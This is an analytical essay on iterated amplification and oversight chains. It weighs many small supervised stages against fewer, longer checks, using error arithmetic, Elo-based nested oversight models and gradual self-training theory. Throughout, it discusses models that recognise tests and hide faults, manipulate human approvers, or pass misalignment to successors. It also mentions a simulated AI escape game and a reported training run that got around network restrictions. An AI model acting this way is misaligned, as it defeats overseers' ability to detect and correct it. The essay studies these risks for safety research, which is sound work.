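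Armstrong writes T[n] for the tasks of model n and P[n] for the policies it can choose among. Developers may well be able to ensure that model n + 1 is aligned on the old tasks T[n] with the old policies P[n]. But they need it to be aligned on the new tasks T[n+1] with the new policies P[n+1], and the previous model's success is weak evidence for that. For example, suppose an AI doesn't care how much energy it uses, and its consumption grows tenfold at each stage. If it starts at one watt, it seems harmless for several stages, but after ten it uses ten gigawatts. The AI's attitude to energy never changed, so a check for drift between successive models would have found nothing.

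The usual reply is that the chain has to preserve corrigibility, not a complete set of values. Under Christiano's self-referential definition of the property, an aligned model avoids misaligned actions and also judges its successor in a way that preserves this same property. This answers the charge that the concept is undefined, but it also makes the property difficult to test, because people would have to establish how a model will judge successors that don't exist yet.

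Armstrong also worries that the human supervisor could end up selecting for manipulation. If a person asks several copies for a plan and stops as soon as one looks good, training will favour models that win approval quickly. After a few more stages, the models might be very good at manipulating the person, even though each small step looked like an improvement to whoever approved it.

Armstrong is more hopeful about a chain that stops early. People might amplify their abilities moderately, perhaps for ten stages, and use the result to work out what human preferences are and how to specify them. On this view, small steps would still have some value because they introduce fewer new tasks and powers between checks, even though they don't reduce the total number.

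### Faults that appear only in new conditions

In *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, Jeremy Gillen compares building a corrigible AI to building a cargo ship that can only be tested on a lake. Testing soon reveals leaks and excessive drag, which the builder fixes. After that the tests reveal no more problems, but without a theory of how ocean storms differ from lakes, the builder still doesn't know whether the ship will survive a storm after ten years of wear.

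The severe test comes when an AI has run several large research projects, improved its own design and thought hard about its goals. Gillen expects repair to stop making progress before then. A corrigible model would report any fault it noticed, but it may be no better than its developers at predicting how it will behave in conditions it has never met.

The natural reply is to go through the change slowly, in many small stages, with repairs along the way. Gillen accepts that every repair improves the odds a little, but he expects the benefit to level off quickly. He argues that a very capable model that found it no longer wanted correction might recognise the tests and pass them, and that training against any bad behaviour developers see may only hide it.

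His analogy is strongest if the important change comes suddenly, like a storm. If a model's attitude to correction shifts gradually, there may be a period when the shift is large enough to detect but the model can't yet hide it. Small steps give people more chances to detect the shift during that period. Nobody knows whether there would be such a period, or how long it would last.

### Whether repair keeps pace

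Christiano's view depends on errors being repaired faster than new ones arrive. Suppose each stage introduces two new errors, and the people and models involved then repair a quarter of all the errors present. The number of errors before each round of repair levels off at 2 ÷ 0.25, or eight. If smaller steps halve the number of new errors and the repairs stay as good, it levels off at four. But if shorter stages also halve the share that gets repaired, it levels off at eight again, the same as with larger steps. The carry-over factor r must be far enough below 1 for the remaining errors to be tolerable.

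To check whether faults are being repaired faster than they appear, researchers could plant a known number at each stage and measure what share the next stage removes. A fall in reported faults would not be enough evidence, because the checks might be getting worse. Christiano's argument would be weaker if the share removed fell as models became more capable, or if each stage added just as many new faults however small the steps were. The evidence against it would be stronger still if planted faults disappeared from tests but returned once the model had new tasks or powers.

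The first model must also be aligned enough to actually help. To test this, researchers could give a model a small, known misalignment and ask it to help train a successor. If Christiano is right, the model will report the problem, or at least try to make its successor what the users want. A model that hides the misalignment or deliberately passes it on is outside the basin. If models do this even when the misalignment is very slight, the basin is much narrower than Christiano hopes, and adding stages would only give such models more successors to influence.

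## The case for fewer stages with longer checks

A third view focuses on reviewers' time. If a developer has limited hours of skilled review, every extra stage leaves fewer hours for the others, so it may be better to build fewer models and examine each one thoroughly.

### Amplifying only once

The most extreme version uses only one amplification step. Each distillation loses a little reliability, so not repeating the process keeps those losses from compounding. Developers would train a model to imitate people, run a very large number of copies together for a long time, and use what the group produces. Imitating 100 or 1,000 top researchers and running the copies at high speed might be enough, because a small number of such researchers do a large share of important research.

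Running so many copies could take too much computing power. Developers could instead train a second system to predict the result of a huge computation without carrying it out, much as a physicist can treat a distant cluster of stars as a single object. But this seems to bring back the original problem, because a system that predicts what the group would say is a distillation of the group. It would have to learn from computations small enough for people to run, then predict the result of one that nobody can run. That may be a larger jump than any single stage in an ordinary chain.

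The plan also depends heavily on the first copies. Realistic imitations of people might behave sensibly only in familiar situations and for short periods, and a large group of them might be neither useful nor safe. Repeated amplification might correct this by drawing models towards the same good behaviour from different starting points, much like Christiano's basin of attraction, but a single step has no such correction. However, people can compare the first copies directly with the humans they imitate and spend all their review time on one model.

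### Stopping at a human-level researcher

A more popular plan is to stop once AI systems can do alignment research about as well as people. In *Alignment MVP*, Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, described an AI system that is aligned enough to speed up research on aligning more capable systems. He called this an alignment MVP, after the software industry's "minimal viable product", the simplest version of a product that is good enough to use.

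Several features of this goal make a long check more manageable. The system doesn't have to be smarter than the best human experts, because it can work faster and try more things in parallel. It also doesn't need to act in the real world or use the open internet. It doesn't even need to be fully aligned, as long as it sometimes gives researchers useful information.

Leike also argues that judging an idea is often easier than having one, so people could ask a model for a million ideas and keep the best. This may work less well than it sounds. Suppose ten of the million ideas are good, and a reviewer recognises all ten but also mistakes one bad idea in 10,000 for a good one. The reviewer will keep about 110 ideas, about 100 of them bad. Leike points out that if people can't recognise a good proposal even with AI help, they will have the same trouble with proposals from other people. That is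 true, but human researchers don't produce a million candidates, so there are far fewer chances for a bad one to look good.

In 2023 OpenAI made this plan the goal of a team. AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) describes the aim as building a trustworthy human-level alignment researcher and using it to solve the remaining problems, all within four years. The team later collapsed. Leike now works at Anthropic and, according to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, still thinks building a model people can trust with alignment research is much easier than aligning a superhuman one directly.

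Joe Carlsmith, also at Anthropic, adopts the same milestone. In *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, he argues that the problem may need a lot of work quickly, and human researchers are slow and few. *Can we safely automate alignment research* lists ways the plan could still fail after reaching the milestone, including too little data, too little investment and too little time for the automated researchers to finish the work. For example, a developer that spent months examining its human-level AI researcher and then gave it two weeks to solve alignment would have gained very little.

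Carlsmith also sees a circularity in the plan. An AI system capable and empowered enough to help much with safety could also disempower people, so it would already need to be substantially aligned. The check at this point therefore has to be very good. Transformer asked alignment researchers how they would decide whether a model was ready, and they knew of no public benchmark for this and no agreement on what would be good enough. Seth Herd, a researcher at the Astera Institute, added that good behaviour as a chatbot is very little evidence of how a much more capable model will behave when it works more independently.

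Longer checks may not solve this. Bowkis and colleagues argue that nobody can measure the alignment of a sufficiently advanced AI directly, because that would mean putting it where it could do serious harm and watching what it did. So researchers have to measure a substitute, such as honesty on test questions. However long they spend measuring it, they won't find faults that it doesn't reflect.

AI agents have made progress on narrower problems. In experiments by Anthropic, they looked for ways to reduce ten known alignment failures. The best method they found against deception outperformed ideas from experienced researchers and still worked on a model 4.5 times larger, which is encouraging for a plan with large steps. But these failures had benchmarks for scoring each attempt, and it is much harder to score whether a whole research programme has overlooked something.

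### Dividing a fixed review budget

The following example shows when a few long checks are better. Its numbers are illustrative, and the conclusion changes when the assumptions do.

Let the capability gap over the whole chain be G = 1, so each of n equal stages covers 1/n. Suppose the expected number of errors per stage is 0.002 + 0.1/n². The first term is a risk that comes with any round of training, however small, and the second is proportional to the square of the gap the stage covers. Over the whole chain, the expected number of errors is n times as large, or 0.002n + 0.1/n.

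Now suppose people have 400 hours for checks and divide them equally. Each 100 hours spent on a model cuts the share of errors that remain unfound to 1/e, or about 37%. A check at one of n stages lasts 400/n hours, so its miss rate is exp(−4/n). If each error faces only the check at the end of its own stage, the expected number of undetected errors is

(0.002n + 0.1/n) × exp(−4/n).

The last column of the table changes one assumption, so that 40% of errors escape a check of any length.

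| Stages (n) | Errors introduced | Miss rate if checks can find every error | Undetected errors | Undetected errors if 40% escape any check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.102 | 1.8% | 0.0019 | 0.0419 |
| 2 | 0.054 | 13.5% | 0.0073 | 0.0260 |
| 4 | 0.033 | 36.8% | 0.0121 | 0.0205 |
| 5 | 0.030 | 44.9% | 0.0135 | 0.0201 |
| 7 | 0.028 | 56.5% | 0.0160 | 0.0209 |
| 20 | 0.045 | 81.9% | 0.0368 | 0.0401 |

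Without any checks, seven stages are best. With fewer stages, the large gaps cause most of the errors, and with more, the fixed risk of 0.002 per stage adds up. These two sources of error balance at n = √(0.1/0.002), or about 7.1.

When checks can find every error, one stage is best. Merging seven stages into one introduces 3.6 times as many errors but makes the miss rate about 31 times lower. This result comes from the exponential formula, in which the fourth hundred hours of checking finds the same fraction of the remaining errors as the first. The budget must also be large enough that a single check using all of it would miss less than about 22% of errors. Otherwise, the best number of stages jumps to five.

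When 40% of errors escape every check, a single stage becomes the worst choice in the table. Its long check finds nearly every error that a check can find, so almost all the remaining risk comes from errors that no check would reveal. The only way to have fewer of those is to introduce fewer, and smaller gaps do that. Five stages are best, though four to seven are nearly as good. Two stages already beat one when about 10% of errors escape every check.

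If the fixed risk per stage were zero, a chain of 51 or more stages would do slightly better than a single stage, even with the exponential formula. The checks would be almost useless, but the steps would be so small that there would be very little to find.

All of these results assume that an hour of checking is equally effective however large the gap is. That is hard to believe, since people can probably understand a slightly better model much faster than a vastly better one. Suppose reviewers find errors n times as fast when the gap is n times smaller. They have only 1/n of the time at each stage, so the two effects cancel and the miss rate is 1.8% however many stages there are. The best number of stages is then seven, the same as without checks. The case for few stages therefore holds only if review gets harder slowly as the gap widens and few errors are undetectable by any check.

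### Inspection on a production line

Factories face a similar decision about where to look for defects. Lindsay and Bishop (1964) and White (1966) wrote early papers on how to divide inspection among the stages of a production line. A simple calculation shows why it can be best to inspect everything at some stages and nothing at others.

Let inspecting one item cost c, let a share d of items be defective, and let a defective item cost L if it continues down the line. If the factory inspects a share f of its items and finds every defect in them, the average cost per item is

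fc + (1 − f)dL.

Inspecting one more item costs the factory c and saves it dL on average. If 2% of items are defective, inspection costs $1 per item and a missed defect costs $80, each inspection saves $1.60 on average, so the factory should inspect every item. If a missed defect costs only $30, each inspection saves 60 cents, less than it costs, so the factory should inspect none. Inspecting half the items is never better than both inspecting all of them and inspecting none. The same holds for a production line with several stages, as long as the total cost changes linearly with the share of items inspected at each stage when the other stages' shares stay fixed.

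Checks on AI models don't fit this assumption well. The first hours of a check usually find more errors than the last, so each extra hour helps less. In the budget example, if each check could find only the errors from its own stage, equal time for equally risky stages would be best. Moving ten hours from one check to another would cause the first to miss more errors than the second would gain.

There are still two reasons to concentrate the time in fewer checks. First, each check may require preparation. If reviewers need 50 hours to learn how a new model works and build tests for it, preparing for eight checks would use up the whole 400-hour budget, while preparing for one would leave 350 hours to search for errors. Second, a later check can also find errors from earlier stages, just as one inspection of a finished car can reveal faults from many steps in its production.

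But unlike a defective car door, a misaligned model may help build and inspect the next model, so leaving it unchecked for several stages can be much more dangerous than letting a bad part continue down the line.

### Small steps with a few thorough checks

The budget example ties the number of checks to the number of stages, but developers can choose them separately. They could take many small steps and save most of their review time for a few points along the way.

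To compare the designs, suppose that an error passes in full to every later model, that later checks find old errors as easily as new ones, and that people can remove any error they find. Every design below has the same 400 hours and the same formulas for errors and checks. In the last column, errors that escape one check escape all of them.

| Design | Undetected errors | Undetected errors if 40% escape any check |
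|---|---|---|
| 1 stage, one 400-hour check | 0.0019 | 0.042 |
| 7 stages, a 57-hour check after each | 0.0051 | 0.014 |
| 7 stages, 200-hour checks after the fourth and seventh | 0.0019 | 0.012 |
| 7 stages, one 400-hour check at the end | 0.0005 | 0.012 |

The mixed designs do well in both columns because they have the small gaps of a long chain and the long checks of a short one. Under these assumptions, it is best to use all the review time at the end, when every error is already present.

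That rule would be dangerous in practice. If the final model recognises the tests and hides its faults so well that the last check finds nothing, a single check at the end leaves all 0.028 expected errors in place. Two checks leave about 0.014, because the first took place while the model was weaker. A single check also means that six unexamined models in a row supervise their successors, compared with at most three when there are two checks.

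A thorough check makes sense just before a change that would make earlier evidence unreliable, such as a model gaining internet access, beginning to supervise its successor, or becoming able to manipulate its own training. Armstrong's objection, that good behaviour on old tasks is weak evidence of good behaviour on new ones, applies most strongly at these points. A thorough check also makes sense before a step that would be hard to reverse.

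Between the thorough checks, developers can use lighter methods that need people only when something looks wrong. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes one such system, in which automated monitors watch a model's internal activity and refer suspicious cases to automated investigators. If an alarm may involve a serious breach, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that the system adds 20% to the computing cost of running the models it monitors. The amount of staff time it requires is harder to estimate, because it depends on how often the alarms go off.

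OpenAI's decisions that August also resembled a mixed design. The company held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while using smaller runs to study the model's behaviour and collect evidence of alignment. The smaller runs were useful partly because they came before a much larger commitment.

Developers may also agree on checkpoints in advance. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes that developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before their models pass each of a series of capability thresholds. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants to base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Developers would stop at a shared limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a definite milestone. However, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes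 Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), the proposal doesn't specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it.

Perplexity has the advantage that different companies can report it. But a model could become able to do something dangerous, such as escape from its test environment, without any sudden change in its perplexity. A checkpoint based on a single measure of general ability might therefore be in the wrong place.

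### Safety cases before training continues

A long check needs a standard of success, or it may just be a long period in which nobody happens to find a problem. One way to set that standard is a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, which require the developer to show why a system is safe. Passing a few tests isn't enough.

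In September 2026, OpenAI proposed applying this idea before deployment. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a full safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star". It acknowledges that the arguments will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power stations, because each new level of AI capability brings new complexity.

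*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by 卜, describes a proposed review in which someone other than the safety case's author writes a dissenting report, looking for holes in the argument and independently estimating the risk. The training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Developers should also have a plan ready to pause every run that relies on the safety case if a new security flaw or other problem later undermines it.

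The dissenting report seems especially valuable. Several vetoes add little if every leader reads the same document and the flaw is in something missing from it. Someone whose job is to attack the argument has more reason to look outside the document, although a colleague at the same company may still share its assumptions.

OpenAI's proposal doesn't specify how many stages a chain should have or show that fewer would be better. But it requires more skilled time for each frontier run, which gives a developer with few reviewers a reason to do fewer runs. If the developer kept the same number of runs and hurried the safety cases for all of them, the benefit could disappear.

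The guidelines also cover only part of the process. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that they apply to reinforcement learning and exclude internal and external deployment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a further safety review before a model moves from research into internal use, and another before its public release. For a chain of supervisors, the review before internal use is probably more important, because the successor's training may begin before the public release.

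### Waiting before the next stage

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in November 2026 that the company would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the capabilities of later ones. The wait gives human researchers time to study the model, as Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) explains. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* notes that 14 days is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends.

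A waiting period also limits the number of stages. If every new model had to wait 14 days before helping with the next, there could be at most 26 stages a year, however fast training became. A 60-day wait would allow at most six, and a 90-day wait four. Clark's 50 generations would take nearly two years with 14-day waits and more than twelve years with 90-day waits.

These limits apply only if every stage triggers a check. Anthropic's trial covers models that advance the frontier of performance, so it might not cover a series of small internal improvements. A long fixed wait, such as 90 days for each new model, could also give developers a reason to make every step larger, which would leave reviewers with a bigger change to understand. A wait that grew with the size of the improvement would weaken that incentive.

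Anthropic also exempts security and safety research once it has confirmed that the model is safe to use internally. The exemption is understandable, since a new model may be the best tool for finding faults in other systems. But during those 14 days the model could help design its successor's tests. If the first check missed a misalignment in the model, the waiting period won't stop it from weakening those tests.

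Time is also useful only if people spend it on checks. In fourteen days, a team of ten might do 800 hours of careful checking, or they might be busy with other work. Anthropic says it has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others. That increases the total hours available for review, which helps whether a developer prefers many stages or few.

### What long checks cost

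Merging stages has drawbacks even when the final check is excellent. The larger step introduces more errors, and the developer relies on one examination to find them. If that examination has a serious flaw, no later one can catch what it missed.

Waiting longer between checks may waste more work. If each of seven stages takes a month, a fault from the first stage wastes a month of work if the first check finds it, and up to seven months if only the last one does. Retraining the faulty model may not be enough, because later models may have learned from its answers. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that OpenAI wants developers to be able to trace everything a misaligned model contributed to, including data it generated and answers it graded, so that they can remove the effects. With such a record, infrequent checks would waste much less work, but developers have to create it before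 anyone knows which model is at fault.

Stopping for checks also delays development. After an AI model in training got around network restrictions on 20 September 2026, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI says the pause had "a real competitive cost". Anthropic postponed the first phase of training for its next model by at least six weeks, more than a third of the average interval between the Claude releases counted earlier. No incident had forced it to do so, and The Straits Times reports that the extra time helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security issues.

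Whether such delays reduce the overall risk depends on what other developers do in the meantime. Suppose a careful developer has an 80% chance of reaching some capability first, using four stages with a risk of 0.0121, while its rival uses twenty hurried stages with a risk of 0.0368. If the careful developer switches to one stage with a 400-hour check, its own risk falls to 0.0019, but it may lose its lead. In this illustration, the switch reduces the overall risk as long as the careful developer's chance of finishing first stays above about 57%. It could therefore accept a fairly large delay, provided that the long check lowers its risk as much as assumed.

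Both companies want rules that would reduce this penalty for developers that check their models carefully. OpenAI argues for shared standards so that more cautious developers don't fall behind. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. But he argues that developers need to slow down enough to proceed safely, and he wants legislation to require the waiting periods.

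## Mathematical models of the best number of stages

The best number of stages depends first on how quickly the risk of failure at each stage falls as the steps get smaller. Clark's calculation does not address this relationship, and the budget example assumed a formula for it. Researchers have tried to derive it mathematically in two ways. One approach treats supervision as a contest between an overseer and a model that tries to escape oversight. The other studies classifiers trained on their own labels.

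### Supervision as a rated contest

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, borrow the Elo system, which chess players use to compare their strength. Each player has a rating, and the difference between two ratings predicts who will win. If the overseer has rating A and the model it oversees has rating B, the overseer wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400)).

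Equal ratings give the overseer a 50% chance. A lead of 200 points gives it 76%, and a lead of 400 gives it 91%.

Engels and colleagues give every AI model two ratings in each game, one for overseeing and one for evading oversight, because a model can be much better at one than the other. They then compare these ratings with the model's general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots. They admit this measure is imperfect.

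They expect skill at any game to go through three phases as a model's general ability rises. At first the model is too weak to play at all. Then its skill rises in a straight line, and finally it levels off because there is nothing left to learn, as with a perfect player of noughts and crosses. Results from a simple counting game with a known winning strategy roughly matched this pattern. In the middle phase, the slope is the number of rating points a model gains in the game for each point of general ability.

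### From one contest to a chain

Engels and colleagues call a chain of such contests nested scalable oversight. If the chain has to cover a gap of G points in general ability, each of its n stages covers G/n. The chain succeeds only if the overseer wins at every stage, so its chance of success is the product of the overseer's chances of winning each stage.

The result also depends on the domain gap, D, which is the final model's rating for evading oversight minus the first overseer's rating for overseeing. When both slopes are 1, the chance of success is

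P(n) = [1 + 10^((D − G + G/n)/400)]^(−n).

G − D is the overseer's head start, or its lead over a model of equal general ability. In each stage, the overseen model is G/n points more capable than its overseer, which reduces that head start by the same amount.

Suppose the general gap is 400 and the domain gap is 0. The head start is then 400 points.

| Stages | Gap per stage | Overseer's remaining lead | Success at each stage | Success of the whole chain |
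|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 200 | 200 | 76.0% | 57.7% |
| 3 | 133 | 267 | 82.3% | 55.7% |
| 4 | 100 | 300 | 84.9% | 52.0% |
| 10 | 40 | 360 | 88.8% | 30.6% |

Two stages are best. Going from one stage to two cuts the risk of failure at each stage from 50% to 24%, which makes up for having to succeed twice. Going from two to four only cuts it to 15%, which doesn't make up for having to succeed four times. The overseer can't lead by more than 400 points, however small the steps become, so it loses at least 9% of the time. This minimum risk plays the same role as the fixed risk per stage in the budget example.

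If the game favours the model being overseen, the head start is negative, and the overseer would probably lose even to a model of equal ability. Suppose the general gap is still 400 but the domain gap is 600. A single stage succeeds 3.1% of the time. With two stages, the overseer wins each contest 9.1% of the time but wins both only 0.8% of the time, so one stage is better, though it still almost always fails. Every extra stage multiplies the chance of success by a number below one half, and smaller steps can't compensate for that. Engels and colleagues prove that one stage is best when the head start is zero or the domain gap is very large, and their numerical results suggest that the same is true in between.

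At the other extreme, when the overseer has a very large head start, the best number of stages approaches G × ln(10)/400, or one stage for every 174 points. For a gap G of 1,500 points, this gives 8.6, so nine stages in practice. If the first overseer outrates the final model by 800 points, a single stage fails about 1% of the time, while nine stages together fail about 0.004%.

Counterintuitively, the mathematical model predicts that if the domain gap stays at 0 while the general gap increases from 400 to 800, the best achievable success rate rises from 58% to 88%. This happens because the final AI model is now much more capable in general but no better at evading oversight. AI models at the first overseer's level must therefore be worse at evading it than before, which makes the early stages easier. In practice, a more capable AI model would probably also be better at evasion, so this prediction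 is not a reason to want a larger gap.

### Estimates for four games

Engels and colleagues measured the slopes in four games. Mafia is a game of social deduction, Debate has a judge choose between two opposing arguments, Backdoor Code is a search for hidden faults in programs, and Wargames simulates an AI's attempt to escape. They then calculated how well supervision would work with the best number of stages and a general gap of 400 points.

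| Game | What happens as general ability rises | Estimated success at a gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | The judge improves, the debaters hardly change | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Both sides improve, the overseers faster | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Both sides improve, the model hiding the fault faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | The overseer improves, the escaping model hardly changes | 9.4% |

The four figures aren't really comparable, because a judge picking a side at random in Debate would be right half the time, while a player acting at random in the other games would almost never win. Debate's 51.7% is therefore close to guesswork, even though it makes Debate look much safer than the other games.

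In the three games where overseers improve faster, the best number of stages rises with the gap. In Backdoor Code, two stages are best only when the gap is in a middle range. Overseers have the advantage among weaker models but lose it among stronger ones, so a single stage is best again when the gap is large enough. Long chains are a concern in this kind of game because the later stages go badly.

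However, stronger models did better at Backdoor Code mainly because they produced a working fault more often. Once they had one, they were no better than weaker models at hiding it. If they eventually produced a working fault every time, they could no longer improve in this way, and the slope might flatten. Engels and colleagues assume that the slope never flattens.

The estimates also go beyond the data. The 14 models in the experiment ranged from 1,103 to 1,377 on the general scale, and the best was a version of GPT-4o from early 2025. A gap of 400 points is therefore wider than the 274-point gap between the weakest and strongest models.

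Even the favourable worked case falls far short of the standards other dangerous technologies must meet. Engels and colleagues mention the American requirement that a nuclear reactor have less than a one in 10,000 chance of core damage per year. For a two-stage chain with a general gap of 400 to fail only once in 10,000 attempts, the overseer would need a head start of about 1,920 points, nearly five times the one in the example.

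The standard matters more if developers have to run such chains repeatedly. Engels and colleagues define a "control half-life", the time until the chance of having kept control falls to one half. If each whole chain fails 42% of the time, as in the two-stage case, the half-life is 1.3 chains. If each fails 1% of the time, it is 69 chains. The calculation is the same as Clark's, with a whole chain in place of each generation.

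### What the contest leaves out

Engels and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They tested only single stages, not a chain of them. They instructed models to deceive the overseer, and models that became deceptive through training might behave differently. Their formula treats the stages as independent, but errors at one stage could make errors at another more or less likely.

As in Clark's calculation, dependence between the contests could change the result considerably. The two-stage chain would succeed 76% of the time if an overseer that wins the first contest always wins the second, but only 52% of the time if failures in the two contests never coincide.

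The multi-stage formula still seems to be untested. It also assumes that an overseen model becomes a trustworthy overseer as soon as it loses, which no contest of this kind can test. Catching a model that hides a fault is useful, but someone still has to train the model to stop hiding faults.

A less obvious limitation is the assumption that every model in the chain tries to escape. In the terms used earlier, the error per stage, p, is 100%, and only the miss rate depends on the size of the step. This leaves out half of the argument for small steps, because Christiano also expects a small step to make misalignment less likely. The next table adds p to the worked case and counts a stage as a success if the new model is aligned or the overseer catches it.

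| Stages | Success if 10% of new models are misaligned | Success if the share falls with the step (10% divided by n) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| 2 | 95.3% | 97.6% |
| 3 | 94.8% | 98.2% |
| 4 | 94.1% | 98.5% |
| 10 | 89.4% | 98.9% |

If p is 10% whatever the size of the step, two stages are still best, though only barely. If p falls in proportion to the step, success keeps rising slowly towards 99.1% as stages are added, so there is no best number. People who agree about how hard it is to catch a misaligned model could therefore still disagree about the best number of stages, because they disagree about how often a small step creates one.

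The contest also has no variable for how thorough each check is. An overseer's rating is the same whether it has an hour or a month, so dividing the review time among more stages doesn't weaken the checks. One could account for this by assuming that a hurried overseer has a lower rating. In the worked case, two stages that each get half the time are better than one only if halving the time lowers the overseer's rating by less than about 47 points. If the rating drops by 100 points, two stages succeed 41% of the time, compared with 50% for one stage. Nobody has measured the actual drop, and it might differ greatly between tasks such as reading code and judging an argument.

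*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) does include a reviewer with limited attention, but it models individual actions by an AI agent, not a chain of stages. A program decides which actions to approve automatically and which to refer to a person. If it refers too few, it approves dangerous actions itself, and if it refers too many, the person gets tired and starts approving them without checking properly. The safest approach is therefore to refer only some of the actions, and how many depends on how much the person can handle. The paper stresses that this result follows directly from the assumption that reviewers tire and is not a finding about real people. The assumption is plausible, though, and would make a long chain of hurried checks look worse than the Elo formula does.

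### Classifiers that train on their own labels

The other line of research is about classifiers that learn from labelled examples and then have to classify unlabelled data that has changed over time. For example, a classifier might learn to sort school portraits from the early twentieth century into men and women, and then have to sort unlabelled portraits from decades later, when hairstyles and clothes are different.

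In gradual self-training, a classifier labels photos from slightly later years than those it was trained on, and a new classifier trains on those labels. The new classifier then labels the next few years, and so on for T steps. This resembles a chain of supervisors in that each classifier after the first learns only from its predecessor and is never given the true labels.

Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, show why small steps might help. They construct a case in which the first classifier is right about every original example and wrong about every example two shifts later. Retraining it directly on its own labels for the final examples doesn't help, because those labels are all wrong. But if the classes are cleanly separable, data is unlimited and each shift is small enough, retraining it on its own labels after each shift keeps the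 error at zero.

Whether a shift is small enough depends on the margin, the distance the classifier is trained to keep between the examples and its dividing line. If no example moves further than the margin, any example that started more than that distance from the line on the correct side stays on that side, so the classifier still labels it correctly.

Trouble starts when the classifier is slightly wrong at the outset. Kumar and colleagues measure its loss, which counts each wrong answer as 1 and each narrowly correct answer as something between 0 and 1. If each shift is a share s of the margin, the loss can grow as follows:

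1. An example that gets a wrong label after the shift must have been wrong or close to the line before it, so its loss was at least 1 − s. The share of wrong labels is therefore at most the old loss divided by 1 − s.
2. Even the best possible classifier would disagree with those wrong labels, so the wrong labels make it look worse in training than it is.
3. The new classifier may agree with them instead, and then it makes the same mistakes on the real task.

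The wrong labels can therefore do damage twice, and the loss can grow by a factor of 2/(1 − s) at each step, plus smaller terms. Ignoring errors from limited data, the final loss after T steps is at most exp(cT) times the initial loss, for some constant c.

The guarantee also depends on the size of each step, so fewer steps are not always better. Suppose the whole shift is twice the margin and is divided equally among the steps. With one or two steps, each step is at least as large as the margin, and there is no guarantee. Under the full bound, [2/(1 − s)]^(T+1), the loss can grow by a factor of up to 1,296 with three steps, 1,024 with four, 1,372 with five and 2,187 with six. Four steps therefore give the best guarantee. Beyond four, each extra step adds another factor of more than 2 to the bound, and making the steps smaller only partly offsets this.

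An upper bound can be far too pessimistic, so Kumar and colleagues also construct a case in which the loss does grow exponentially. Starting from half the initial loss, it doubles every two steps until it reaches 50%. A classifier with an initial loss of 0.1% could have a loss of 1.6% after ten steps and 50% after twenty, even with unlimited data. This is the closest thing to a proof that hidden error amplification can happen. Small errors can compound when each learner relies on the last, but the example doesn't show that they usually do.

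### When errors add instead of multiplying

Wang, Li and Zhao (2022), in *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation*, reach a much milder conclusion. They assume that a small change in an example can change the classifier's output and its loss only by a limited amount, and that the classifiers aren't too complex. Under these assumptions, each step adds to the error instead of multiplying it. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the final error is at most

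initial error + TΔ + T/√n + 1/√(nT),

where n is now the number of examples at each step and Δ is the average distance between one set of examples and the next.

The term TΔ is the total distance the data move. Dividing a direct path into more steps doesn't change this distance, but a detour increases it, as *Transfer learning via interpolating structures* (2026) also notes. The term T/√n is the error that builds up because each step learns from a limited sample. The last term shrinks as T rises because each extra step adds n examples.

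The two results don't contradict each other. An additive bound can also exceed 100% if the data shift far enough, so it doesn't rule out the bad case that Kumar and colleagues found. The methods also differ slightly. Kumar and colleagues turn each output into a definite label, while Wang and colleagues mostly analyse training on the raw scores. A new classifier could fit raw scores perfectly by copying the old classifier, so it is perhaps less surprising that training itself adds so little error. But copying the old classifier doesn't help much if the aim is to produce a better supervisor.

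He, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Gradual Domain Adaptation*, give a formula for the best number of steps, which had already appeared in the 2022 paper. If L is the direct distance from the first set of examples to the last, and Δmax is the longest average step allowed, the best number is the larger of

L/Δmax and (1/(1 + Δmax√n))^(2/3),

again apart from constants and logarithms in the second expression.

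The formula is less informative than it looks, because its second expression, as written, can never exceed 1. If the distance is 1, the longest allowed step is 0.1 and there are 10,000 examples per step, the second expression is 0.2 and the first is 10. The formula then gives the fewest steps that the limit on step length allows. It doesn't determine that limit, which is what a developer would most want to know.

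The omitted factors can also be very large. For a three-layer network with 10,000 examples, one of the logarithmic factors in the bound is about 2,400, so the guarantee would allow an error rate above 100%. The theory gives a reason to expect a best number of steps, but it can't yet be used to calculate one for a real system. Experiments broadly support the idea that a best number exists. Wang and colleagues found that error fell and then rose as they added steps, while *Learning Domain Trajectories with Flow Matching for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2026), which develops a newer method, reports that the gains from adding steps levelled off.

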